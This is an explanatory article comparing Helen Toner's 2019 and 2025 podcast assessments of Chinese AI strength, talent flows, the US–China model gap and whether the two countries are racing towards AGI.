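# Helen Toner on Chinese AI and US–China competition: her 2019 and 2025 assessments compared

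## The two interviews and what "AI" meant in each

Helen Toner is an Australian-born policy researcher who works on artificial intelligence (AI), national security and China. In 2019 she helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, which she now runs. The United States and China are the two leading countries in AI, and CSET has made what American officials should make of that one of its main subjects from the start. Toner discussed it in long interviews in 2019 and 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Both times she talked about how strong Chinese AI is, whether the two countries are racing, and what the US should keep from China. What people meant by "AI" changed a good deal between the two interviews, so a fair comparison has to start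 with that change.

### Toner and CSET

Toner studied chemical engineering and languages at the University of Melbourne. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed her in *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, says she has worked on AI policy full time since 2016. Early on, she advised policymakers and grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. She then spent nine months in Beijing, where she studied the Chinese AI scene as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI and took 20 hours of Chinese classes a week. While there, she got the chance to join CSET. Open Philanthropy gave the new centre $55 million, its largest grant up to then, and Toner became director of strategy.

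From 2021 she also held an unpaid, part-time seat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In late 2023 she and three other members voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and she left the board. This history may be relevant to her criticism of OpenAI's business in the Gulf states in the second interview.

She took over CSET from Dewey Murdick on 2 September 2025, as CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* announced. Her title was still interim executive director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026, but by August 2026 her staff profile, CSET's *Helen Toner*, listed her as executive director.

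### The two conversations

Episode 61, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), came out on 17 July 2019, when CSET was about six months old. Rob Wiblin hosted it and Keiran Harris produced it. On 7 June, Toner had testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that Congress created to look for risks in American dealings with China. The hearing agenda, *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2019), lists her on the opening panel, which was about US–China competition in AI. Much of the first part of the interview goes back over that testimony, including its evidence on talent and its warning against restrictions.

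The rest is largely career advice. Wiblin wanted listeners to consider working in AI policy, and he asked about degrees, security clearances, life in Beijing and whether to learn Chinese. Perhaps a third of the conversation is about China, including some discussion of visas and food.

Toner said that nine months in Beijing left her "in no way qualified" to call herself an expert on China, and later said she was not a China specialist. But she had picked up a sense of how people there regarded the various companies, how censorship worked in practice, and which outside commentators were worth following. She could hold everyday conversations in Chinese but struggled at professional conferences. When Wiblin asked whether even this amateur knowledge helped her in Washington, she said the cynical answer was yes, because most other people in the room knew less. CSET, her employer, described her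 in a 2025 announcement as widely regarded as an expert on AI and national security in both countries. An employer's description may be generous, but she had spent six more years on the subject by then.

Wiblin also disclosed at the start of the 2019 episode that CSET's biggest donor funded 80,000 Hours too. The donor was Open Philanthropy, Toner's former employer. In 2025 she said that CSET still had a lot of money from Open Philanthropy and worked hard to keep funders from influencing its findings. Nothing in either transcript suggests that the money shaped what she said about China. It more likely affected which topics she and Wiblin found worth discussing. Toner said in 2025 that the two of them came from the same social and intellectual circle, which had long been interested in extreme risks from AI, and that such circles are prone to groupthink.

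The second interview, episode 227, dates from 25 September 2025, about three weeks into her new job, and came out on 5 November. Wiblin opens his summary by asking why, if the US is racing China to build superhuman AI, the two governments are barely talking about how to use it. The conversation also covers the OpenAI board, data centres in the Gulf, AI in the armed forces and how worried to be about AI in general. The titles give some idea of how much the framing changed between the interviews. The 2019 title mentions "emerging technologies" and national security, while CSET's notice of the second interview is headed *The Geopolitics of AGI* (2025).

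### 2019: machine learning and the electricity comparison

In the first interview, "AI" meant machine learning, software that finds patterns in data and uses them to judge new cases. Wiblin observed that companies mostly used it to suggest videos and music. Toner agreed and added that systems at the time were brittle, easy to fool and far from ready for a battlefield.

Her main message to the commission had been that AI was a general-purpose technology, with uses throughout the economy. CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI*, a short summary of the testimony, opens with the same point. She thought officials tended to picture AI as something like a rocket or an aircraft, a distinct object that a country can own and guard. Others compared it to nuclear weapons, which she thought was a poor comparison. A country either can or can't build a nuclear weapon, and if it can, its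 weapons can be counted and sorted by type. She saw no equivalent in AI, which she described as software gradually getting better. Even among weapons, it is hard to say whether some, such as land mines and automated missile defence systems, count as autonomous.

She preferred to compare AI to electricity, though she allowed that no analogy is perfect. An office can't electrify itself by buying one electric gadget, because it first needs the infrastructure. Electricity also changed armies much more through communications, transport and supply than through electrically powered weapons. Toner expected AI to follow the same course, affecting the Pentagon first in data storage, logistics, personnel and finance, well before drone swarms fought each other over the South China Sea.

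This is why Toner found the question "who's going to get AI first?" slightly strange. It assumes that AI is a single thing to get, and that getting it before the other side is what counts. Both assumptions look doubtful if the same question is asked about electricity. The advantage went to those who wired up factories and cities and learned to run them differently, rather than to whoever first generated current. Toner asked instead who would use AI in what ways, and who could bring it into widespread use.

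Wiblin pointed out some weaknesses in the electricity analogy. Rich countries probably electrified earlier, he said, and the extra wealth may have helped their colonial ambitions. If so, being early with a general-purpose technology can matter a lot, but over decades and through economic growth. He also noted that two people can't use the same electricity, whereas millions can run copies of one algorithm, so AI might spread and transform things faster. Toner agreed with this second point. She added that AI depends on a community of researchers who react to policy, and she knew of nothing similar in the history of electricity. But she didn't claim to know that history well, and had been looking up books about it just before the interview. The comparison seems most useful as a corrective to the nuclear one, and it had little support as a forecast of how AI would develop.

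Her second test for the same purpose, which she thought came from Ryan Calo of the University of Washington, was to replace "AI" with "advanced statistics" in any claim and see if it still made sense. For example, "The US must keep AI within its borders" becomes "the US must keep advanced statistics within its borders", which is silly. Wiblin joked about guarding the t-test, a textbook method for comparing two averages. The test identifies statements that treat a whole field of knowledge as an object.

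Toner pointed out an exception. A particular trained model, or a dataset for some critical system, is more like a specific application, and states can keep specific applications secret, as they do with their hacking tools. This was a minor point in her 2019 argument, but by 2025 much of the argument was about particular models.

Wiblin also asked whether Toner or anyone in Washington thought about the possibility that machine learning systems might pick up language and general reasoning and turn to new tasks the way people do. Toner replied that she didn't consider this in her day job, though it was interesting to read about on the weekends. Washington had what she called a healthy scepticism towards the idea, and CSET worked on decisions that officials would face soon.

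That answer described CSET's remit and was not a prediction that such systems would never come. Labenz says that Toner had seen a need to prepare for transformative AI since 2016. In another 2019 podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, her CSET colleague Elsa Kania listed a race towards "something akin to artificial general intelligence" among the things people might mean by winning in AI. Toner told Wiblin that CSET had left itself room to switch subjects in case AI lost its relevance, as blockchain had, although she guessed that it wouldn't.

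### 2025: AGI

By the second interview the weekend reading had become the day job. Three terms run through the conversation.

- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The term is loose, and Toner remarked that governments agree on very little about it, including whether anyone could build it soon.
- A **frontier model** is one of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time.
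- **Compute** is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models.

Toner's 2019 argument was based on the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, which people put to many uses. The argument does not depend on AGI, although the "general" in the two terms is easy to confuse. AGI would be a single system that itself has a wide range of abilities.

The 2019 conversation hardly mentions compute and treats researchers and data as the inputs to AI, though by Toner's later account CSET was already studying chips that year. Compute comes up throughout the 2025 interview. Toner told 80,000 Hours that the clearest trend of the past 10 to 15 years was progress through ever larger computing clusters and ever more money per system. The cost of matching any given result then falls quickly, she said. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was expensive and very difficult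 to build, but a model like it has since become easy to recreate. So some of what she had found missing in 2019 now existed, since one can count chips and date both the first model to reach a certain level and the rivals that catch up.

Toner also discussed self-improving AI, meaning AI that does the research needed to build better AI. CSET had held a workshop on it, and the resulting report came out in January 2026. Toner was struck by how hard the participants found it to name an observation on which those who expect this research to take off and those who doubt it would differ. The doubters expect bottlenecks and ceilings, so when progress is fast they conclude that it will reach the ceiling sooner. Those who expect a take-off treat failures as temporary. When AI agents can't click the right part of a screen, they blame a flaw in the interface or a gap in training, and expect that fixing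 it will bring more speed. Toner thought both positions were self-consistent, and found this disheartening.

When Wiblin asked whether AI was a tool or a new form of life, Toner said, "I don't know yet." They had been discussing "AI as normal technology", the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI will remain something people use and control. Toner liked their distinction between what a system can do and what people give it the power to do. She agreed that people were handing over that power fairly cautiously so far, but was less sure they would stay cautious. She gave the example of war, where acting faster than the enemy is a huge advantage, which gives commanders a reason to let machines decide. Evidence of AI carrying out long, messy tasks by itself was one thing that would shift her view. In September 2025 she thought that year's news about such tasks had been a little disappointing,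 since agents still couldn't book flights reliably, though she was sure they would eventually manage it.

### What this does to a comparison

Toner went back to the 2019 interview before recording the second one, and her brief comment on it was about CSET. She said that in 2019, describing the centre mostly meant explaining that AI and national security were big topics and deserved a research centre, which was "kind of a novel idea" then. She didn't say which of her earlier statements about China had held up, and Wiblin didn't ask her to, so any such assessment has to come from other people comparing the two transcripts.

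Toner was wary of "race" language in both interviews, but similar sentences in the two transcripts can be about different things. In 2019 she had in mind an arms race in a technology that resembled electricity. In 2025 she had to address the idea that the first country to build self-improving AI might gain a permanent lead. If that idea is right, "who gets AI first?" is no longer a strange question, and comparing AI to electricity doesn't answer it.

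Chinese strength was also measured differently in the two interviews. In 2019 it mainly meant the ability to attract and keep good researchers, and in 2025 it mainly meant how many months a Chinese model trailed an American one. A country could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Her early warning about restrictions concerned an open field of research, whereas the later debate was about chips, the machines that make them and the files that contain a finished model. Where her answers differ, she may have changed her mind, the facts may have changed, or she may have been answering a different question.

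Wiblin's questions also account for some of the shift. AGI came up in 2019 only because he asked about it, once, while in 2025 he asked about it repeatedly. But Toner still called AI a general-purpose technology in the second interview, and gave that as one reason Washington found it so hard to say what its China policy was for.

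## How strong Chinese AI is: talent, data and the gap between models

In the summer of 2019, the conventional wisdom was that China would soon take the lead in AI. Vanian (2019) reported this in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, along with the opposing view of Jeffrey Ding, a China researcher at Oxford, who thought people exaggerated China's abilities. Toner's first interview, with Wiblin and Harris, came out eight days later, and her view was close to Ding's. She discussed which country was better placed to get researchers and data, but didn't say how many months or years China was behind.

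### Talent and immigration

Wiblin raised the common expectation that China's larger population would let it overtake the US in AI research, as it was doing in the size of its economy. Toner had told the commission that the competition for talent was the US's to lose. She thought Americans easily forget how many of the world's best researchers want to work in their country. In Beijing she had two friends who studied machine learning at Tsinghua, one of China's best universities. Both assumed that American companies offered the best summer internships, and expected not to get one because so many others wanted them.

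Toner's main statistical evidence was a chart of where inventors move, which she had attached to her testimony. Reading from it, she told Wiblin that China lost around 50,000 people "a year" and that the US gained around 190,000. But the chart, from *Global Talent Flows* (Kerr, Kerr and colleagues, 2016), covers a whole decade of patent filings, from 2001 to 2010.

The chart also counts entries in patent records rather than individual people, so an inventor named on ten applications counts ten times. The records give each inventor's nationality and country of residence. Over ten years, the US had about 194,600 entries for foreigners living there and 11,100 for Americans living abroad, a net gain of about 183,000, or roughly 18,000 a year. China had a net loss of about 49,000, or roughly 5,000 a year. Toner did say that she was eyeballing the chart, and that patent holders were not the same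 as AI researchers. Her slip made the flows for both countries look about ten times too large, so the contrast between them still holds.

In the same records, about 55% of the entries for Chinese inventors in the 1990s were for people living abroad. The share fell to 27% in the following decade, because the number of inventors in China grew much faster than the number who left.

Toner hadn't seen a similar chart for AI researchers but guessed that it would have much the same shape. Evidence from around that time supports her guess. Fortune (2019) quoted a report by the DigiChina Project, a research group, which called the US a "massive net importer" of AI talent, and cited an estimate that nearly three-quarters of Chinese AI researchers went overseas after training in China. The Paulson Institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* describes a tracker based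 on papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The tracker also showed that researchers' movements favoured the US.

Toner expected China to get gradually better at keeping its own talent, but she couldn't see it becoming a hub for people from other countries without massive political change. Her first prediction looks right, and China has also started producing far more top researchers. According to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, 35% of the top 2% of AI researchers came from the US in 2019 and 10% came from China. Over the next three years, the American share fell by 7 points and the Chinese share rose by 16, which would leave the two countries almost level at 28% and 26%.

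These figures end in 2022 and count researchers by country of origin, so a Chinese researcher at a Californian company counts towards China. They don't show where researchers prefer to work, which was the subject of Toner's claim. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* notes that Chinese researchers make up a significant share of leading American teams, and that major international awards have rarely, if ever, gone to breakthroughs made at Chinese institutions. But awards often come years after the work, so they reveal little about the last few years. If a growing share of the best researchers comes from China, the American lead depends more than it did in 2019 on letting them into the country.

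In 2019, Toner called easier immigration for AI scientists a "no-brainer" if one ignored politics. But any immigration bill tended to grow into an attempt to reform the whole system, so CSET was looking for changes that agencies could make without Congress, such as adjustments to the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers.

By 2025 US policy had gone the other way. Toner told 80,000 Hours that the Trump administration's many measures deterring skilled immigrants, along with its cuts to science funding, were among its most damaging actions for US competitiveness. She saw no strategy behind them, only factions pursuing their own priorities. She argued, much as she had in 2019, that the US has far fewer workers of its own than China or India, so its ability to import talent is a large advantage that they can't easily copy. She added that officials in 2019 had tended to see skilled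 immigration as good for the economy but purely a risk for national security, and that some of CSET's earliest work had set out the security benefits.

Older research gives some reason to take the warning seriously. Kerr and colleagues report that 70% of software engineers in Silicon Valley in 2013 were foreign-born. They also describe a study which found that after an earlier cut in skilled-worker visas, American universities attracted fewer and weaker applicants from the affected countries, compared with a handful of countries that the cut didn't touch. Skilled people also tend to go where other skilled people already are, so a place that loses some of its advantage can go on to lose more. Some economists find that immigrants mostly displace local workers and add little innovation overall, but Kerr and colleagues think the weight of the evidence is against them. These findings don't measure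 how the policies of 2025 have affected AI research, but they suggest that any damage would show up late, as students choose other countries.

### Data and government effort

China's other supposed advantage in 2019 was data. Toner credited the investor Kai-Fu Lee with the line that if data is the new oil, China is "the Saudi Arabia of data". The argument was that China has a huge population and weak privacy rules, so its companies can collect more data, and more data makes better AI.

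Toner objected that oil is an all-purpose input, whereas the data a machine learning system needs depends on what the system is for. It therefore matters who has which data and what they could build with it. She was willing to bet that the AI systems most important for security would have little to do with consumer data. Satellite and drone imagery seemed much more relevant, and she thought the US had a massive lead there.

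She did acknowledge that researchers were getting better at transfer learning, training a system on one set of data and then using it for a different problem, and that consumers' chat logs might be of some use for language understanding. This complication turned out to matter more than the rest of the argument. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of general text, and people then use it for all sorts of tasks, so text did become something like an all-purpose input.

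Even so, the Saudi Arabia comparison now looks weak. Text was more useful than the shopping and payment records that people had in mind, and Asialink argues that the US has the larger collection of publications and internet text, especially in science and technology. Toner was right to doubt the Chinese advantage, though partly for a reason that no longer holds. The commission she had testified to still held a hearing on "data dominance" in April 2026. Her CSET colleague Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told the commission that competition was also intense in finance, semiconductors and models.

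When Wiblin asked whether Beijing really was making a huge push to lead in machine learning, Toner said yes. She had no doubt that it was taking "more concerted and more serious action" than the US government, but she said that how likely the push was to succeed was a separate question.

### The 2023 estimate: two to three years

Toner first put a number on the gap in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, she, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued against a claim they kept hearing in Washington, that regulating American AI companies would hand the lead to China. They wrote that Chinese language models were "at least two or three years" behind the best American ones, an estimate that came from Chinese AI researchers they had spoken to.

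They supported it with cases where publicity had exaggerated what a product could do. WuDao 2.0, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine how it processes information.) But WuDao combined several models, which inflated the count, and a higher count doesn't by itself make a model better. The search company Baidu launched its Ernie Bot with prerecorded demonstrations, and users found that it struggled with basic maths. The essay also blamed censorship. Draft rules from April 2023 would have forced developers to verify that their training material was true, which is very hard to do with text collected from the whole web. One Chinese chief executive joked that the country's models couldn't even count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989 and the Tiananmen Square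 protests.

The estimate was probably too high even when it appeared. Ding, who had measured the lag for an earlier report, told Asterisk in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* that Chinese labs had needed about one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, later measured the widest gap since 2023 at 14 months. Test scores can differ from the impressions of people in the field, and researchers who struggle to keep up may well feel further behind than they are. But Toner's estimate seems to have fallen later partly because the earlier one was too high, and only partly because the gap narrowed.

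The essay's claim that Chinese developers would struggle to take the lead has held up better. It compared them to a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, because they kept up by copying research from abroad. Developers can get very close to the leaders that way without being able to overtake them, but the essay treated how far behind Chinese models were and whether they could get ahead as a single question.

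### The 2025 estimate: six to 12 months

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model a few months earlier with o1. Some people went back to the 2023 essay and called its estimate of a two-to-three-year gap a joke. When Wiblin asked Toner about it that September, she agreed that the estimate was "clearly not right anymore", but she thought that people who saw no gap at all were overstating things too. She still stood behind the essay's main point about regulation.

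She based her new estimate on two comparisons. She put the gap between o1 and R1 at three months, the smallest anyone had observed, which surprised and impressed her. But she cited Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, who had argued that o1 would be the easiest reasoning model to copy because the method was new and needed little compute at that stage. For the second comparison, she said that OpenAI had previewed its next version, o3, in December 2024 and that, as far as she knew, no Chinese company had shown anything as good by late September. That gap was already nine months and still growing. She settled on "something like six to 12 months" and could imagine going higher.

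The result depends a good deal on which dates one picks.

| Start | End | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Preview of o1, 12 September 2024 | Preview of R1, 20 November 2024 | 2.3 months |
| Preview of o1, 12 September 2024 | Release of R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Full release of o1, 5 December 2024 | Release of R1, 20 January 2025 | 1.5 months |
| Preview of o3, 20 December 2024 | Toner's interview, 25 September 2025 | 9.2 months, if still unmatched |
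| Full release of o3, 16 April 2025 | Toner's interview, 25 September 2025 | 5.3 months, if still unmatched |

Toner's figure of three months is a fair middle value for o1, though no pair of dates gives exactly that. She was slightly wrong about o3, which she said OpenAI had released in January 2025. Only a smaller version, o3-mini, came out then, on 31 January according to Epoch AI, and the full model followed in April. Her figure of nine months therefore holds only if one counts from the preview, when the public couldn't yet use o3. That is a reasonable starting point for judging what a lab can build, but less so for judging what people can use. Counted from the April release, the gap was only a little over five months.

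Toner's claim that nobody in China had matched o3 was roughly right but debatable. DeepSeek released an improved R1 on 28 May 2025 and described it as approaching o3. In July Alibaba released a Qwen reasoning model that, by Alibaba's own figures, beat o3 on some maths and coding tests and fell short on others. If the May model counts as a match, it came about five months after o3's preview and six weeks after its full release. Toner had good reason not to count such models, because OpenAI sold o3 as a complete product that was very good at using tools such as web search, while the Chinese companies released only models. Test scores miss much of that difference. She called the comparison "very murky".

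### Measurements since then

Averaging over many models avoids relying on the choice of dates. Epoch AI combines dozens of standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how much later Chinese models reach the level of American ones. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average over that period, with a range of four to 14 months. The data run up to December 2025. The average is towards the lower end of Toner's range.

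People sometimes quote a smaller figure for the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap at four months in early 2026, up from three between 2023 and October 2025. China is known for its open-weight models, but American companies such as Meta have released them too, so this gap isn't a measure of China against the US.

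In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek. Its main finding is the title of an online discussion about it, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. DeepSeek did worse on CAISI's held-out tests, which developers can't see in advance, than on public ones. One participant in the discussion thought DeepSeek had tuned its model to the public tests, and added that a less charitable reader might say the US government had found American models to be best on tests that only the US government can run. Both points seem fair. If the first is right, scores on public tests make the gap look smaller than it is.

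In March 2026, the AI safety research programme SPAR compared several methods of measuring the gap between Chinese and American models and found that its size varied almost fivefold depending on the metric (SPAR 2026). It also found that companies' own scores were on average about five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between Chinese and American companies.

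It is harder to say which way the gap is moving. SPAR found that it had narrowed substantially since 2023. But Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (June 2026) judged that American companies had regained some of their advantage over the previous year, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Both findings can be true if Chinese developers narrowed the gap quickly until early 2025 and then fell slightly further behind.

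Some of the people building Chinese models are pessimistic as well. Justin Lin of Alibaba told a conference in Beijing that a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, thought the gap might be widening. He reasoned that Chinese companies publish many of their best systems while American ones largely keep their strongest models closed, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. If he is right, comparisons of released models make China look closer to the US than it is. The usual explanation for the lag is a shortage of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculated that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu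 and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined.

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which renewed the argument over the gap between Chinese and US models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) reviewed the 35 tests Moonshot had published. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose the tests, so K3 is probably somewhat weaker than these results suggest. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open-weight model, but as Toner and her co-authors had warned about WuDao, parameter count isn't evidence of quality. Still, anyone who believed the 2023 estimate would hardly have expected a result this close.

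Toner's estimate of a six-to-12-month gap has therefore held up reasonably well, though the range was wide and she offered it tentatively. The measurements cover only models, and in 2025 she thought China might be strong in something they don't cover.

### Robotics and manufacturing

In 2025, Wiblin asked Toner what CSET might notice early next, as it had with AI and export controls. She chose robotics and advanced manufacturing, which she saw as closely related because both are essentially about making sophisticated machinery in large numbers. CSET hadn't started work on this yet, and she said she wanted to learn more about it.

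She had in mind an "industrial explosion", a term she had borrowed. If AI succeeds, countries may rush to build power plants, data centres, ever better robots and the factories to make them. She thought China was "really well poised" to benefit from this, and wondered how the US could improve its position. She also thought American debates about manufacturing focused too much on jobs and neglected what the country and its allies could produce.

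In 2019 Toner mentioned robots mainly as an example of slow progress. She said machine learning did best where it could get quick feedback, and that gathering data took much longer with physical machines than with software. She also listed America's attractions, and infrastructure was the only one on which she conceded that China might compete. By 2025 she saw infrastructure as a possible Chinese advantage, but she gave no figures, and the advantage depends on AI setting off a building boom.

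## Whether the two countries are racing, and what China wants

A country can be close behind another without aiming for the same thing, so the size of the gap between Chinese and American models doesn't show whether the two countries are racing. Wiblin raised the idea of a race in both interviews. Toner preferred to talk about competition both times, but gave different reasons each time.

### 2019: one part of a wider competition

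In 2019 Wiblin asked whether people in Washington worried too much or too little about the strategic effects of AI. Toner said it varied hugely from person to person, but she suspected the hype was "a little bit higher" than it should be. She liked the old line that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short term and underestimate it in the long term.

Wiblin wondered if the arms race was a fantasy that had got Americans excited. Toner didn't go that far. She told Wiblin and Harris that she found it more helpful to see AI as one part of a larger competition, in which China was growing richer and stronger and taking a new place in the world. She said AI was the glamorous part and sometimes took up more of the discussion than it deserved.

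She explained the background in another 2025 interview, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, with Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter and podcast. Around 2017, people in AI would ask why anyone talked about a race with China and give technical reasons why AI wasn't one. Toner had to tell them they were missing the wider context. National security officials were reorganising their work around China and saw AI as one small part of that, so these arguments seemed irrelevant to them.

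In the 2019 transcript, Wiblin used the word "hyperventilation" for American reactions to Chinese investment in machine learning. Toner answered that the Chinese push was real, but she had doubts about its purpose. She said Beijing's public messaging was almost entirely economic, and that she had come across very little talk of AI races while living there. She also warned against drawing strong conclusions about motives from that messaging.

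Wiblin also suggested that slow bureaucracy might calm things down, since neither military could adopt AI quickly. Toner thought it might help a little, but she said that it is a military's job to be paranoid and that the US had previously underestimated how fast China could develop new capabilities.

She told the Future of Life Institute that same year about an episode she found "a little bit farcical". The Obama administration published a white paper and a research plan on AI in 2016, and China apparently decided it needed a strategy too. By the time the Chinese plan came out in 2017, the US had a new administration, and people in Washington were alarmed that China had an AI strategy and they didn't. The two governments only had to react to each other for this to happen, whether or not either believed in a race. That is one reason to take race language seriously even if it describes the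 technology badly.

### The Party's aims, social credit and Xinjiang

When Wiblin asked what people got most wrong about China, Toner said they underestimated how far the Communist Party treats stability and control as its main goal. She didn't think China was an especially good fit for the Cold War comparison Americans tend to make, because the Soviet Union wanted to spread its ideology around the world.

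Given its priorities, the Party might develop surveillance technology for use at home and then benefit from it abroad, or it might spend so much attention and money on controlling the population that less remains for international ambitions. Toner found the second more logical, though she said either could be right. Wiblin inferred that there needn't be much conflict if the US left China's domestic aims alone, but Toner wouldn't put it that simply. She said China cared a great deal about its borders and territory, and that a shift in the naval balance could matter for Taiwan and the South China Sea.

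Her preferred reading assumes that control at home and influence abroad compete for the same resources. Sometimes they don't, since Chinese companies also sell surveillance systems to other countries. But some later evidence supports her reading. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a Beijing with economic troubles at home that used the May 2026 summit to extend a trade truce and gain time. CSIS also thought Beijing wanted the US to put pressure on Taiwan, so domestic worries hadn't made China give up its aims there.

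Toner thought Western coverage had overblown China's social credit system, a set of schemes for rating how trustworthy people and companies are, but she worried that listeners would conclude there was nothing to fear. The government's plans were concerning, she said, though still prototypes. She described social credit as a small part of a much larger apparatus that included widespread surveillance, censorship that could delete a private message without telling the sender, and the camps in Xinjiang, where the government was imprisoning Muslims.

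Xinjiang had also changed how she saw some of her earlier work. In 2018 she co-wrote a report on malicious uses of AI with 25 others. They had wanted a report that almost everyone could support, with obvious villains. By 2019 she thought it would be much harder to make such a clear distinction, because of how the Chinese government was using AI for surveillance.

Still, she wasn't convinced that Chinese surveillance threatened American security. People around her in Washington worried that China would spread authoritarianism by exporting its systems, but she hadn't heard a compelling full version of that argument. She suggested that the US might respond to the abuses as a human rights problem instead. This distinction seems useful, because a government can do terrible things to its own people with AI without gaining any advantage over another country. Anyone arguing for restrictions needs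 to show which of these problems they are meant to address.

Toner also wanted Americans to think about US interests rather than US supremacy, and to ask what arrangement they could accept if China's rise was lasting. In 2019 she called such discussions "a little bit heretical." By September 2025 she thought Washington had become less hawkish over the previous three to six months, partly because President Trump's position on China was unclear.

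### 2025: a race needs a finish line

Toner told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that she was "perfectly happy to say that we're competing with China on AI". She objected to the word "race" because it implies a finish line, where whoever crosses first wins and coming second is worth nothing.

Self-improving AI might create a finish line, because its gains would compound and the country that got there first could pull away from a rival that had been only slightly behind. But AI may instead keep advancing while people put it to more uses. Coming second would then still be worth a lot, and the competition would continue.

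She thought it was unclear which of these would happen, and that treating AI as obviously winner-take-all was "a pretty risky proposition", because it makes certain trade-offs look obviously good. She told ChinaTalk that American AI companies were citing competition with China to justify everything from faster permits for data centres to avoiding regulation. The risk that China would steal a finished model also weakens the case for haste.

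She leaned towards the second possibility. In the ChinaTalk interview she argued that AI might stay "jagged", very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, which would make an automated researcher that makes ten years of progress in six months less likely. She said such rapid progress could still happen, but it wasn't her best guess.

Her doubts about a race therefore depend more on a forecast about the technology than on what she knew about China. Someone who expects self-improving AI within a few years could accept her reasoning and still conclude that there is a race.

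Toner's own organisation, CSET, may have influenced officials who went on to use the race framing she distrusts. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how the Biden administration came to see a race towards AGI in which the US had to stop China from getting there first. It lists CSET among the groups that appear to have shaped the administration's thinking.

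### Applications, AGI and an ambiguous term

Wiblin asked whether China was racing to build AGI. Toner began by citing recent articles by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre. Both men had argued that the US was too fixated on AGI, while China was sensibly putting AI to use.

Her colleagues William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang replied in a short CSET post. They agreed that American companies concentrated too much on large language models, but argued that China was pursuing applications and AGI at the same time, by several routes. Besides large models like DeepSeek's, Chinese researchers were working on AI modelled on the brain, systems that link brains to computers, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world.

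Several leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most likely route to an early form of AGI. They argue that contact with the world keeps a system tied to reality, gives it limitless data and lets it learn by itself. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reported that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring this approach. If it works, a robot in a factory is both a practical application and a step towards AGI. This also makes it hard to test the claim that China is interested in AGI, because almost any spending on robots can be counted as evidence for it.

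Toner accepted her colleagues' conclusion. China's big official programme at the time was AI Plus, which pairs AI with sectors such as manufacturing and healthcare, but she thought the government could also promote AGI.

China's intentions are harder to read because its usual term for AGI is ambiguous. The term, 通用人工智能, literally means "general-use artificial intelligence". It can refer to a machine that matches people at nearly everything, or just to a model like ChatGPT that does many different jobs. English has separate phrases for these. Chinese writers sometimes use the English letters "AGI" or write about superintelligence, which makes their meaning clearer.

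### Is the Chinese leadership AGI-pilled?

Toner recommended ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, for understanding what the leaders themselves believed. It defines "AGI-pilled" as believing that AI able to outdo people in essentially every kind of thinking will probably arrive within years rather than decades, and that this justifies investing on a huge scale. Much of the debate is about how to interpret the same events.

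| Event | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, called for developing 通用人工智能 | Everyone was talking about AGI, so the leaders must have meant it | A later article in the *People's Daily* explained the term as AI that can do multiple tasks |
| The industry ministry and local governments funded "AGI" projects | Officials are turning towards AGI | The ministry wanted data centres with just 1,024 AI chips, and listed AGI alongside the metaverse |
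| Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang met DeepSeek's founder in early 2025 | DeepSeek changed the leaders' minds | The best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware companies, and policy still favoured applications |
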